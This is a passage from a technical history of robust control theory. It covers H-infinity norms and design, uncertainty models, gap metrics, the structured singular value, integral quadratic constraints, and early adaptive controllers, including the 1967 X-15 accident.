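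Without well-posedness, the small-gain theorem does not guarantee that a solution exists. For example, a block g that multiplies its input by 1/2 if the input is below 1 and by -1/2 otherwise has gain 1/2. Adding 1 to its output and feeding the sum back as its input gives u = 1 + g(u). The first case gives u = 2, which is not below 1, and the second gives u = 2/3, which is below 1, so neither value satisfies the condition for its case. The equation therefore has no solution, and the theorem's bound |u| ≤ 2 holds only vacuously.

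Lean also cannot check whether a definition matches what an engineer means by it, as Doll and Shames stress. Lean's mathematical library still lacks the existence theorem for differential equations that would turn a plant model into an input-output system. The worked input-output example in Doll and Shames's library is multiplication by a bounded function, which is far simpler than a model of an aircraft.

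### The H-infinity norm

For a stable linear system with transfer function G, the H-infinity norm is

‖G‖∞ = the largest value of σ(G(jω)) over all frequencies ω,

where σ is the largest singular value of a matrix, the most it can stretch any vector. With one input and one output, σ is simply |G(jω)|, so the sensitivity peak M of the previous section is ‖S‖∞. The H refers to the Hardy spaces of complex analysis. The norm is also the largest ratio of output to input in the energy norm, which makes it the gain that the small-gain theorem needs. It obeys ‖GH‖∞ ≤ ‖G‖∞‖H‖∞, so bounds on parts combine into a bound on the whole.

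No formula gives the norm in a fixed number of steps, but a finite test decides whether it is below a chosen number γ. For a system x' = Ax + Bw with output z = Cx, the norm is below γ exactly when the matrix

[A, γ⁻²BBᵀ; -CᵀC, -Aᵀ]

has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. For x' = -ax + w with output x, the eigenvalues satisfy λ² = a² - 1/γ², so the test succeeds when γ > 1/a and the norm is 1/a. For larger systems a computer repeats the test, halving the interval for γ each time.

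### Describing the model error

A robust design needs a set of plants that contains the real one. The usual sets combine an unknown stable system Δ, with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1, and a known weight W, a stable transfer function whose magnitude |W(jω)| is the largest error expected at each frequency. Since Δ may have any phase, the possible values at each frequency fill a disk. Engineers call such a set unstructured. With S the sensitivity function and T = L/(1 + L) = 1 - S, the complementary sensitivity, Doyle and colleagues list four sets and their tests:

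| Error model | True plant | The loop is stable for every Δ if |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | (1 + ΔW)P | ‖WT‖∞ < 1 |
| Additive | P + ΔW | ‖WKS‖∞ < 1 |
| Feedback around the plant | P/(1 + ΔWP) | ‖WPS‖∞ < 1 |
| Inverse multiplicative | P/(1 + ΔW) | ‖WS‖∞ < 1 |

The example from the first section, a misjudged growth rate, belongs in the third row, with W = d and PS = 1/(s + a). The test is again |d| < a.

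Multiplicative errors suit neglected lags and delays, but the standard test assumes that the true plant has as many unstable poles as the model. Young (1998), in *Some Function-Theoretic Issues in Feedback Stabilisation*, calls this a requirement of the method rather than of engineering. A coprime-factor description avoids it by writing the plant as P = N/M, where N and M are stable and share no unstable zeros, and perturbing both, so that the true plant is (N + Δₙ)/(M + Δₘ). For example, the plant 1/s has N = 1/(s + 1) and M = s/(s + 1). Changing M to (s - 0.1)/(s + 1) produces the unstable plant 1/(s - 0.1), although M changes by at most 0.1 at any frequency. The additive difference between the two plants, by contrast, is infinite at zero frequency.

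### The test for multiplicative error

The first test in the table follows from Nyquist's criterion and one identity:

1 + (1 + ΔW)L = (1 + L)(1 + ΔWT).

The nominal loop is stable, so 1 + L winds around zero the right number of times. If |WT| stays below 1 at every frequency, the factor 1 + ΔWT remains in a disk around 1 that excludes zero. The factor then adds no windings, so the true loop is stable. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, a Δ with the right phase makes ΔWT equal to -1 there and puts the loop on the edge of instability. The test |WT| < 1 is therefore exact for this set of errors. It is also the small-gain condition for the loop between Δ and the rest of the system, where the rest has transfer function -WT.

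At each frequency the loop tolerates a relative error of up to 1/|T(jω)|. For the example loop in the previous section, L = 2/(s(s + 1)(s + 2)), this limit is ½√(ω⁶ + 5ω⁴ - 8ω² + 4). The last column gives the relative error |e^(-jωτ) - 1| caused by an unmodelled delay of τ = 0.5 seconds.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Largest tolerated error | Error from a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 12% |
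| 0.5 | 76% | 25% |
| 0.82 | 54% | 41% |
| 1 | 71% | 49% |
| 1.41 | 200% | 69% |
| 2 | 539% | 96% |

The tolerated error falls with frequency up to 0.82 radians per second, where |T| peaks, and then rises quickly because the loop hardly responds to faster signals. The 200 per cent error tolerated at 1.41 radians per second matches the gain margin of 3. A delay of 0.5 seconds passes the test at every frequency, and the longest delay that passes is about 0.65 seconds. The true delay margin is larger, at 0.76 seconds, because a disk also contains errors that no delay can produce.

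The identity also bounds the loss of performance. The sensitivity of the true loop is S/(1 + ΔWT), and its largest possible magnitude at each frequency is

|S|/(1 - |WT|).

This bound equals |S| when there is no model error, and it grows without limit as |WT| approaches 1. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, with |W| set to the exact size of the error, the bound on the worked loop's sensitivity peak is 2.73. The true peak is 2.67 with the delay and 2.31 without it.

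Because S + T = 1, |S| + |T| is at least 1 at every frequency. At frequencies where the model may be wrong by 100 per cent or more, |W| is at least 1, so |S| + |WT| is also at least 1, and no controller can guarantee that feedback reduces disturbances there.

### From a test to a design method

Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981) made the norm a design objective. The quadratic methods of the 1960s minimize the response to a disturbance with one known spectrum, but a designer often knows only a set containing the spectrum. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance may be any of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. Minimizing the worst-case response over the set leads to minimizing the norm of S.

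That norm needs a weight. Physical loops stop responding at high frequency, where S tends to 1, so ‖S‖∞ is never below 1, and for a stable plant no feedback at all would be optimal. Zames instead minimized ‖WS‖∞, with W large where disturbance rejection matters. He showed that, with an exactly known plant, the zeros in the right half-plane set the best achievable value. At such a zero, s₀, the plant's transfer function vanishes and S(s₀) = 1. A stable function has its largest magnitude in the right half-plane on the imaginary axis, and hence

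‖WS‖∞ ≥ |W(s₀)|.

Suppose a designer wants to reduce disturbances tenfold up to a corner frequency c and sets the target ‖WS‖∞ < 1, with W = 10/(1 + s/c). If the plant has a zero at s = 1, meeting the target requires 10/(1 + 1/c) < 1, so c must be below 0.11 radians per second. In *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, Zames and Francis (1983) then used a weighted H-infinity norm to measure both disturbance response and robustness to plant errors.

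A general solution to the H∞ control problem existed by 1984, but it required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) reduced the solution to two Riccati equations and a controller with no more states than the model.

1. Combine the plant and all weights into one generalised plant. Its inputs are the outside signals w and the control u, and its outputs are the signals z to be kept small and the measurements y:

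   x' = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, z = C₁x + D₁₂u, y = C₂x + D₂₁w.

2. Choose a performance level γ. The aim is a stabilizing controller that keeps the norm from w to z below γ.

3. Solve two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation:

   AᵀX + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ - B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0
   AY + YAᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ - C₂ᵀC₂)Y + B₁B₁ᵀ = 0.

4. Check three conditions: the first equation has a stabilizing solution X with no negative eigenvalues, the second has such a Y, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ². A suitable controller exists if and only if all three hold.

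5. Lower γ if they hold and raise it if they fail, until the interval is small enough. Then compute the controller from X and Y.

These equations are for the simplest case, with normalised weights on control and sensor noise. As γ tends to infinity, the terms with γ⁻² disappear and the controller becomes the LQG controller.

For the unstable plant x' = x + u + w₁, with measurement y = x + w₂ and z consisting of x and u, both Riccati equations become (1 - γ⁻²)X² - 2X - 1 = 0 by symmetry.

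| Level γ | X = Y | XY | γ² | Suitable controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 25 | exists |
| 3 | 2.67 | 7.14 | 9 | exists |
| 2.75 | 2.73 | 7.44 | 7.56 | exists |
| 2.7 | 2.74 | 7.51 | 7.29 | does not exist |
| 2.5 | 2.81 | 7.87 | 6.25 | does not exist |

The search converges to 1 + √3, about 2.73. The constant-gain controller u = -(1 + √3)y attains this limit, and its worst-case amplification is the same at every frequency. The LQG controller designed for the same plant with equal weights and noise intensities amplifies the worst constant combination of disturbance and sensor error by 5.37.

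### The disturbance as an opponent

The same Riccati equations occur in the theory of differential games, where two players act on one system with opposite aims. Here the outside signal w tries to make z large, and the control u tries to keep it small. Suppose that the controller can measure the whole state. Differentiating xᵀXx along a trajectory and using the first Riccati equation gives

d/dt(xᵀXx) + |z|² - γ²|w|² = |u + B₂ᵀXx|² - γ²|w - γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx|².

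If the controller chooses u = -B₂ᵀXx, the first square on the right is zero and the right side is never positive. Because xᵀXx is never negative, integrating from x(0) = 0 gives ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every disturbance. The opponent's best choice is w = γ⁻²B₁ᵀXx, which makes the second square zero.

In the numerical example with γ = 3, the worst disturbance is about 0.30x. It pushes away from the target in proportion to the deviation, so it has the same effect as a model error of the kind in the first section, here an increase in the plant's growth rate from 1 to about 1.30.

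Doyle and colleagues show that if the controller has to estimate the state, its estimator includes this worst-case disturbance in its predictions. An LQG estimator predicts with the disturbance set to its average, zero. Real wind does not respond to the aircraft's motion with the worst possible gust, so the H-infinity controller may give up some average performance to protect against a signal that never occurs. In return, the bound holds without any assumption about the probability of a disturbance.

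### Conservatism and the choice of weights

Critics of these methods argue that they guard against errors that cannot happen. Doyle and colleagues accept this criticism in their textbook, describing conservatism as the trade-off for a simple analysis. The degree of conservatism varies from case to case. For the delay above, the disk test failed to guarantee about 15 per cent of the delay that the loop tolerates. For another of the textbook's plants, k/(s - 2) with k anywhere between 0.1 and 10, the test can be exact. The smallest disk that contains all these gains has its centre at k = 5.05 and a relative radius of 0.98, so it also contains phase errors of up to 78 degrees. Yet a constant-gain controller K passes the disk test exactly when K exceeds 20, which is also the true stability limit, because the worst point in the disk is k = 0.1, a gain the plant can actually have.

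A more general defence of the small-gain test is that, when only the error's gain is known, every loop that fails the test has some admissible error that destabilizes it, so a less demanding test would be wrong. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* extends this result to nonlinear plants with nonlinear time-varying errors, using a modified condition based on asymptotic gain. The conservatism therefore comes from describing a known error too loosely. When errors enter at several separate places, a single disk is often far too loose a description, and the structured singular value, covered in the next section, was developed in response. For nonlinear systems, Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) replaced the constant gains with functions, which the section on input-to-state stability covers.

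The dependence on weights is harder to answer. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel presented a design procedure in 1989 and called converting specifications into an H-infinity problem its most difficult step. Even small choices in the weight affect the bound. For a delay of up to 0.1 seconds, Doyle and colleagues suggest the weight 0.21s/(0.1s + 1), which follows the true error closely at high frequency but is twice as large as necessary at low frequency. With this weight, the bound on the worked loop's sensitivity peak rises from 2.73 to 3.42, although the true peak is still 2.67. A weight that is too small is worse, because the guarantee then does not cover the real plant.

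Designers can base the weight W on data. The textbook's method is to measure the plant's frequency response several times, fit a nominal model, and choose a W that exceeds the largest relative deviation at every measured frequency. This W covers only the deviations seen in those experiments, with the plant in its condition at the time. Doyle's 1978 counterexample lost its margins because the LQG problem contained no model error, and an H-infinity optimum can be just as fragile to errors that its designer left out of the problem.

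### The distance between two plants

A designer with two models of a plant may ask whether a controller built for one will work on the other. Comparing their open-loop responses can mislead. Consider

P₁ = 100/(s + 1), P₂ = 100/(s - 1), P₃ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

After a step input, the outputs of P₁ and P₃ never differ by more than 5 per cent of their final value, whereas the output of P₂ grows exponentially. With the controller K = 1, however, P₁ and P₂ give nearly identical stable loops, with poles at -101 and -99 respectively, and P₃ gives an unstable one.

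The gap metric, which Zames and El-Sakkary introduced in 1980, measures the distance between two plants in a way that suits feedback. Young describes it geometrically, using each plant's graph. The graph is the set of all pairs of finite-energy inputs and outputs that the plant allows. For an unstable plant, it includes only the inputs that keep the output finite. The gap is the norm of the difference between the perpendicular projections onto the two graphs, and it lies between 0 and 1.

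Vinnicombe (1993), in *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology*, found a metric that is never larger than the gap and can be read from the frequency response. For plants with one input and one output it is

δ(P₁, P₂) = the maximum over ω of |P₁ - P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that a winding-number condition holds, and 1 otherwise. The condition excludes pairs whose frequency responses are close but which no single controller could be relied on to stabilize. The matching stability margin of a loop is

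b = the minimum over ω of |1 + PK| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |K|²)).

A controller with margin b stabilizes every plant less than b away from the nominal one. Vinnicombe proved that no smaller metric supports this guarantee. The loop also tolerates any errors Δₙ and Δₘ in the plant's coprime factors N and M whose combined size √(|Δₙ|² + |Δₘ|²) stays below b, if the factors are scaled so that |N|² + |M|² = 1 at every frequency.

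For P₁ with K = 1, the margin b is 0.707. The distance from P₁ to P₂ is 0.02, which is below the margin, so the controller is certain to stabilize P₂. The distance from P₁ to P₃ is about 0.89, which exceeds the margin, so the theorem does not guarantee that the controller stabilizes P₃.

Vinnicombe's result also shows how the margin declines, in the form that Young reports. If the true plant is within a distance δ < b of the model, the true loop's margin b' satisfies

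arcsin b' ≥ arcsin b - arcsin δ.

For P₂ this guarantees a margin of at least 0.693, and the actual value is 0.700. A small distance therefore reduces the margin only slightly. Performance also degrades gradually, and Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006) bound its loss in terms of a distance between plants. Cantoni and Vinnicombe (2002), in *Linear feedback systems and the graph topology*, proved for general linear systems that the gap metric gives the weakest notion of closeness under which both stability and performance survive small changes. Under any measure that counts more pairs of plants as close, an arbitrarily small change can ruin stability or performance in some loop.

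## The structured singular value, 1982 to the 1990s

The small-gain test treats everything unknown about a plant as a single error of bounded size. Real plants have several unknowns in different places, such as the gain of one actuator, the lag of another and the stiffness of a joint. Engineers can draw each unknown as a separate block and collect the rest of the loop in one known system, M. The errors then form a matrix Δ with blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Packard and Doyle (1993) point out in *The Complex Structured Singular Value* that unstructured errors in the components become a structured error in the whole system.

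The zeros make a large difference. Take two independent scalar errors, δ₁ and δ₂, and suppose that at some frequency

M = [0, 10; 0.1, 0].

The loop is on the edge of instability when det(I - MΔ) = 0. Here the determinant is 1 - δ₁δ₂, which is zero only if the two errors multiply to 1. At least one of them must then have size 1 or more, so the true limit is 1. But the largest singular value of M is 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. Its limit is lower because the test also covers a Δ whose only non-zero entry, 0.1, lies off the diagonal. This Δ feeds the first channel's signal into the second, where M amplifies it tenfold, but the plant has no such connection.

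The small-gain test can be arbitrarily pessimistic. If 1/τ and τ replace 10 and 0.1, the true limit is still 1 for every τ, but the small-gain limit shrinks with τ. Varying one error at a time, as the flight-control specification quoted earlier prescribed, is too optimistic. If δ₂ is zero, the determinant is 1 for every δ₁, so the loop appears to tolerate an error of any size.

### The definition

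Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, introduced a matrix function that takes the zeros into account and named it the structured singular value, written μ:

μ(M) = 1 / (the smallest σ(Δ) for which Δ has the given structure and det(I - MΔ) = 0),

with μ(M) = 0 if no such Δ exists. As before, σ is the largest singular value. Michael Safonov worked on the same problem in parallel, and Packard and Doyle cite his 1978 work as an early treatment of structured errors. His multivariable stability margin is the reciprocal of μ.

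For a dynamic system, one computes μ(M(jω)) at every frequency and takes the peak. A stable nominal loop remains stable for all stable errors of the given structure whose H-infinity norm is below the reciprocal of that peak.

μ equals the largest singular value when Δ may be any matrix, and the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of an eigenvalue) when Δ must be a scalar times the identity. Every other structure gives a value between these two, which are 10 and 1 in the example.

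### Bounds from above and below

The definition involves a minimum over all structured errors, which has no general formula. In practice, a program computes an upper and a lower bound instead.

The upper bound uses the fact that a change of units cannot affect stability. Rescaling the signals at the first error by a factor d replaces M by DMD⁻¹, where D = diag(d, 1). The errors stay the same, because each one multiplies a signal in a single channel. In the example,

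DMD⁻¹ = [0, 10d; 0.1/d, 0],

whose largest singular value is the larger of 10d and 0.1/d. At d = 0.1 both are 1, so the bound falls from 10 to 1, the exact value of μ.

For larger problems, a computer searches for the best scaling. A bound β holds if M*XM - β²X is negative definite for some positive X = D² that fits the structure, where M* is the conjugate transpose of M. This condition is linear in X, so if two choices of X satisfy it, every weighted average of them does too. The search therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

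Packard and Doyle collect what is known about the gap between this bound and μ. The bound equals μ when there are at most three blocks, each an independent complex matrix or scalar. For four scalar errors, they describe a matrix whose μ is about 0.873 and whose best bound is 1. If the same unknown scalar appears in several places, the bound can be close to 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times μ. The gap is typically much smaller. Engineers at Honeywell, where Doyle worked, found the two bounds within a few per cent of each other before anyone had proved why.

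The lower bound comes from a search for a destabilizing error, since any such error proves that μ is at least the reciprocal of its size. Packard, Fan and Doyle (1988), in *A power method for the structured singular value*, gave an iterative algorithm for this search that combines the standard methods for computing eigenvalues and singular values. It is fast, but it sometimes cycles without converging or settles on an error that is not the smallest. Engineers therefore use the upper bound to certify a loop and the error found in the search to build a specific bad plant to simulate.

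### Performance as one more error

A loop can stay stable under every allowed error and still perform badly. Suppose the specification requires the amplification from an outside signal d to an output e to stay below 1. This is equivalent to requiring that no fictitious error of size 1 or less, connected from e back to d, can put the loop on the edge of instability. A performance requirement is thus a stability requirement with one extra block in Δ. According to Packard and Doyle, the 1982 paper was the first to use this equivalence explicitly for structured errors. The loop is stable and meets its specification for every actual error of size up to 1 if and only if μ for the enlarged structure is below 1.

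This test is still pass or fail. To find how performance declines, take one scalar error Δ and one scalar performance channel:

z = M₁₁w + M₁₂d, e = M₂₁w + M₂₂d, w = Δz.

Eliminating z and w gives

e = (M₂₂ + M₂₁ΔM₁₂/(1 - M₁₁Δ)) d.

If |Δ| is at most δ, the denominator is never smaller than 1 - |M₁₁|δ. The amplification is therefore at most

|M₂₂| + |M₁₂M₂₁|δ/(1 - |M₁₁|δ), as long as δ < 1/|M₁₁|.

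When all four entries are positive, Δ = δ attains this bound. For other phases the true worst case can be lower. With M₁₁ = 0.5 and the other entries equal to 1, the curve runs as follows:

| Error size δ | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.9 | 39 |
| 2 | no bound |

The curve starts at the nominal performance |M₂₂| with slope |M₁₂M₂₁| and ends at the robustness margin 1/|M₁₁|. It has the same form as the factor 1/(a - d) for the misjudged growth rate in the first section.

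A single value of μ gives only one point on this curve. Here μ is 1.78, which guarantees an amplification of at most 1.78 for errors up to 1/1.78, or 0.56. To find the other points, Packard and Doyle multiply M₂₂ by a number α and the two off-diagonal entries by √α, then raise α until the μ of the scaled matrix equals 1/δ. The worst-case amplification for errors up to δ is then 1/(αδ). For δ = 1, μ reaches 1/δ at α = 1/3, which gives the 3 in the table.

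### A distillation column

High-purity distillation shows how far apart stability and performance can be. In a model that control engineers have used as a test case since the 1980s, the operator adjusts two flows, the liquid returned at the top of the column and the vapour boiled up at the bottom. The outputs are the purities of the top and bottom products, in scaled units. The steady-state gains are

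G = [0.878, -0.864; 1.082, -1.096],

and the column responds with a time constant of 75 minutes. Raising both flows by one unit changes each purity by only 0.014, while raising one and lowering the other changes the purities by about 2. The ratio of the strongest to the weakest response is 142.

A natural controller inverts the model, so that each purity follows its own command with a time constant of 1.4 minutes and does not respond to the other's. To raise the first purity by one unit, the controller must eventually raise the flows by 39.9 and 39.4 units. Much of the effect on the purities comes from the small difference between these increases. If one flow is 20 per cent higher than commanded and the other 20 per cent lower, the increases become 47.9 and 31.5, and the difference grows from 0.5 to 16.4. The loop is still stable, but after about a minute and a half the second purity, which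 should not move, has moved by 6.4 times the change commanded in the first.

For the μ test, let the flow errors be 20 per cent for slow changes, rising to 200 per cent for fast ones. Let the specification allow feedback to amplify disturbances by at most a factor of 2, with a tighter limit at low frequency. Write a for the response weighted by the flow error and b for the sensitivity weighted by the specification. If the flow error may be any two-by-two matrix, μ for the inverting controller has a closed form:

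μ² = a² + b² + ab(142 + 1/142).

Without flow errors, the peak of b is 0.50, so the loop meets its specification with a factor of two to spare. The peak of a is 0.53, so the loop is also stable for errors nearly twice as large as assumed. But at 1.5 radians per minute a is 0.512 and b is 0.454, and their product makes μ equal to 5.78. The worst-case curve shows how quickly performance is lost:

| Flow error, as a share of the assumed size | Worst sensitivity, as a multiple of the specification |
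|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.4% | 1 |
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 100% | 45 |

The specification holds only if the flows are accurate to about half a per cent at low frequency, which is difficult for an industrial valve to achieve.

### Designing for μ

To design a controller for the column, one would like to minimize the peak of μ over all stabilizing controllers K. No known method does this directly. Packard and Doyle report that designers minimize the upper bound instead, and the usual procedure is D-K iteration:

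1. Start with the scaling D equal to the identity and find the controller K that minimizes the H-infinity norm of DM(K)D⁻¹, using the two Riccati equations of the previous section.
2. Hold K fixed and compute the best scaling D at each of many frequencies.
3. Fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to these values and absorb it into the generalised plant.
4. Return to the controller design with the new plant, and stop when the peak no longer falls.

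For the column, D-K iteration lowers the peak of μ from 5.78 to about 1, so the loop approximately meets its specification under the full assumed errors. The resulting controller no longer inverts the plant. It also has more states than an ordinary H-infinity controller, because the fitted scalings add their own.

Each of the two minimizations is convex, but the joint problem is not. Packard and Doyle give a small example with two scaling parameters in which some K meets the target only if

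z₁ + z₂ > 2 and 1/z₁ + 1/z₂ > 200.

One of the two parameters must therefore be tiny and the other large, so the acceptable values form two thin strips along the axes with nothing acceptable between them. An iteration that alternates between D and K can settle on a result that is not the best, and the designer has no general way to tell whether this has happened.

### Exact computation is hard

So far the errors could be complex numbers, which suits neglected dynamics with unknown phase. But a mass or a spring constant is a real number, and allowing it an arbitrary phase makes the test pessimistic. Doyle's *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (1985) therefore also considered parameters known to be real.

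Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994) proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that computing μ exactly is NP-hard when the errors are real or a mixture of real and complex. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns another hard problem into a μ problem. The hard problem is to find the largest absolute value of a quadratic expression in x₁ to xₙ, with each variable confined to an interval. The proof treats the variables as real errors. A signal that passes through x₁, then a known gain and then x₂ is multiplied by x₁x₂ as well as the gain, so a network of such paths can reproduce the whole expression as the amplification from an input to an output. The largest absolute value then reaches k exactly when μ does. The μ problem has fewer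 than four times as many parameters as the original, so a fast algorithm for μ would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, showed that even deciding whether the real μ is zero is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can approximate it within a guaranteed factor unless all NP problems have fast solutions. These results concern the worst case, and Braatz and colleagues expected that a combination of bounds, heuristics and branch-and-bound, which splits the range of errors into pieces and tests each, would work on typical engineering problems. The upper bound also remains quick to compute and valid, so a user who relies on it may reject a good controller but will not certify an unstable loop.

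### A margin that jumps

Another difficulty with real errors is that μ can jump when M changes only slightly. Suppose that at some frequency M is a single number of absolute value 1 and phase φ. A complex error of size 1 can always cancel the phase and make 1 - MΔ zero, but a real error of any size can do so only if φ is exactly 0 or 180 degrees. The real μ is therefore 1 at φ = 0 and 0 at φ = 0.001 degrees. Over a range of frequencies, the jump usually disappears from the overall margin because the phase passes through zero somewhere in the range.

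Barmish, Khargonekar and colleagues (1990), in *Robustness margin need not be a continuous function of the problem data*, found a fourth-order feedback loop in which the margin still jumps. The loop has two real errors, q₁ and q₂, and a gain K. As K approaches 3 + 2√2 (about 5.828) from below, the margin for the larger of the two errors tends to 0.417. At K = 3 + 2√2, it is 0.234.

The reason is visible in one of the algebraic conditions for stability. At K = a it reads

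2(4√a - 20 + 10√a·q₁ + 20q₂)²(20 - 2a - 20q₂) > 0.

The squared factor is zero along a straight line in the plane of q₁ and q₂ and positive elsewhere. The line comes within 0.234 of the nominal point, and the loop oscillates without decay at every point on it. If K is slightly below a, the left side gains a small term that is positive along the relevant part of the line. The line of instability then disappears, and the loop loses stability only when the other factor reaches zero, at q₂ = 0.417.

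An engineer who computes the margin at K = 5.827 instead of 5.828 therefore gets 0.417. Barmish and colleagues say this gives a false sense of security. With both errors at 0.234 and K 0.001 below a, the slowest oscillation decays at a rate of about 0.0001 per unit of time and takes about 2,500 cycles to halve. The loop is stable, but no user would accept it. The decay rate changes smoothly with the gain, and the margin jumps only because it treats stability as yes or no. A worst-case performance curve would show the problem as a huge amplification near 0.234.

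Gutman (1992), in *Data and uncertain parameters in robust analysis*, replied that the discussion needed a clearer distinction between data and uncertain parameters. The example treats K as exactly known data, but no physical gain is known exactly. If K were a third uncertain parameter with a range that includes a, the analysis would find the line.

A more general remedy is to add a small complex error to the real ones. Packard and Doyle cite a proof by Packard and Pandey that, under mild assumptions, μ is then a continuous function of the data. The added error also makes the model more realistic, since every physical plant has some neglected dynamics. The software guide *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* recommends allowing for a few per cent of unmodelled dynamics and comparing the margins with and without them. If the new margin is much smaller, the original was very sensitive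 to the model, and the new one is more trustworthy. *On Continuity/Discontinuity in Robustness Indicators* (1991) proposed a related modification of the margin at each frequency.

A grid of test frequencies can also miss the single frequency at which a real error destabilizes the loop. MathWorks notes that MATLAB's current routine finds the correct margin without a grid and needs no added error for this purpose. This avoids the numerical mistake, but a correct margin can still be very sensitive to the data. Braatz and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even where μ is continuous, so adding complex error doesn't make the computation easy.

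### Integral quadratic constraints

The μ test also assumes that the errors are linear and constant in time. If they may be nonlinear or change with time, the scaling D must be the same at all frequencies, which makes the test stricter. Packard and Doyle mention results by Jeff Shamma and Alexandre Megretski suggesting that this stricter test is necessary as well as sufficient. By the 1990s, control theory had separate tests for time-varying gains, saturated actuators, delays and passive components, but a real loop might contain all four.

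In 1997 Megretski and Anders Rantzer brought these tests into one framework. They describe a troublesome component, w = Δ(v), by an inequality that its input and output always satisfy. If v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of v and w, the component satisfies the integral quadratic constraint defined by a matrix Π(jω) when

∫ [v̂; ŵ]* Π(jω) [v̂; ŵ] dω ≥ 0

for every input of finite energy. Connect the component to a stable linear system G, so that v = Gw plus an outside signal. The loop is stable if, for some ε > 0,

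[G; I]* Π [G; I] ≤ -εI at all frequencies.

The theorem also requires that the loop be well-posed and the constraint hold when the component is multiplied by any factor from 0 to 1.

The choice Π = diag(1, -1) describes a component with a gain of at most 1, and the test becomes |G| < 1, the small-gain condition. With Π = diag(X, -X), where X = D² can vary with frequency, the test becomes G*XG - X < 0, which is the upper bound for μ.

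Other choices of Π use information that a gain leaves out. An actuator that follows its command v up to a limit and then saturates has an output w between 0 and v, so w(v - w) is never negative. This inequality corresponds to Π = [0, 1; 1, -2], and the test becomes that Re G(jω) stays below 1 by a small fixed margin at all frequencies. For G = -5/(s + 1), the small-gain test fails because the largest gain is 5, but the real part of G is never positive, so the loop is stable.

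A component that satisfies several constraints also satisfies every sum of them with non-negative weights, so a computer can search for weights that pass the stability test. This search is a convex problem of the same type as the search for D. The constraint for saturation in this example holds for any component whose output lies between 0 and its input, which is why researchers later applied the method to neural networks. Adding a performance channel gives a bound on amplification. Repeating the calculation for increasingly large errors traces an upper bound on the worst-case curve, now for nonlinear and time-varying errors too. How close that bound is to the true curve depends on which constraints the engineer supplies.

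## Adaptive controllers that failed under small modelling errors, 1967 to the 1990s

The controllers in the previous sections keep their gains fixed. An adaptive controller changes its gains while it runs, so the designer needs to know less about the plant in advance. Annaswamy (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describes the goal as real-time control of uncertain systems through adaptation and learning. But the rule that changes the gains forms a second feedback loop, which can also become unstable.

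### The X-15 accident

The X-15 rocket aircraft flew from dense air almost into a vacuum, so the effect of its control surfaces varied enormously. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the desired rate and fed the difference back through a variable gain. A gain changer raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset amplitude. The method relied on detecting the oscillation and had no stability proof.

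The aircraft made 65 flights with this controller, which NASA judged superior to the fixed-gain controllers for flights out of the atmosphere. The controller had a known weakness at high gain, when even a modest command could require the control surfaces to move faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The saturated signals had masked the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to detect, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

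On 15 November 1967 the X-15 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In the timeline given by Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, arcing in an experiment began to disturb the electrical system a minute after launch and continued to do so for nearly three minutes. The aircraft then went into a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5. The aircraft came out of the spin after three revolutions, but seven seconds later the adaptive controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

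The NASA accounts agree that the adaptive controller malfunctioned after the spin and that this led to the break-up, but they don't say it started the accident. Barshi and colleagues trace the origin to the arcing equipment, which nobody had tested for flight conditions, and list the controller's design among the contributing factors. They also believe switching the controller off would probably have prevented the limit cycle. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only fatal flight accident of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

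Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control, whereas a modern adaptive controller recovered. They conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one assumed fault is too little evidence for that. Their simulation also didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin, and the real limit cycle began only after that recovery.

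### A controller with a stability proof

In the 1970s, theorists developed adaptive controllers with proofs of stability. A common type is the model-reference adaptive controller, which adjusts its gains until the plant behaves like a chosen reference model. Take the plant

y' = -y + 2u

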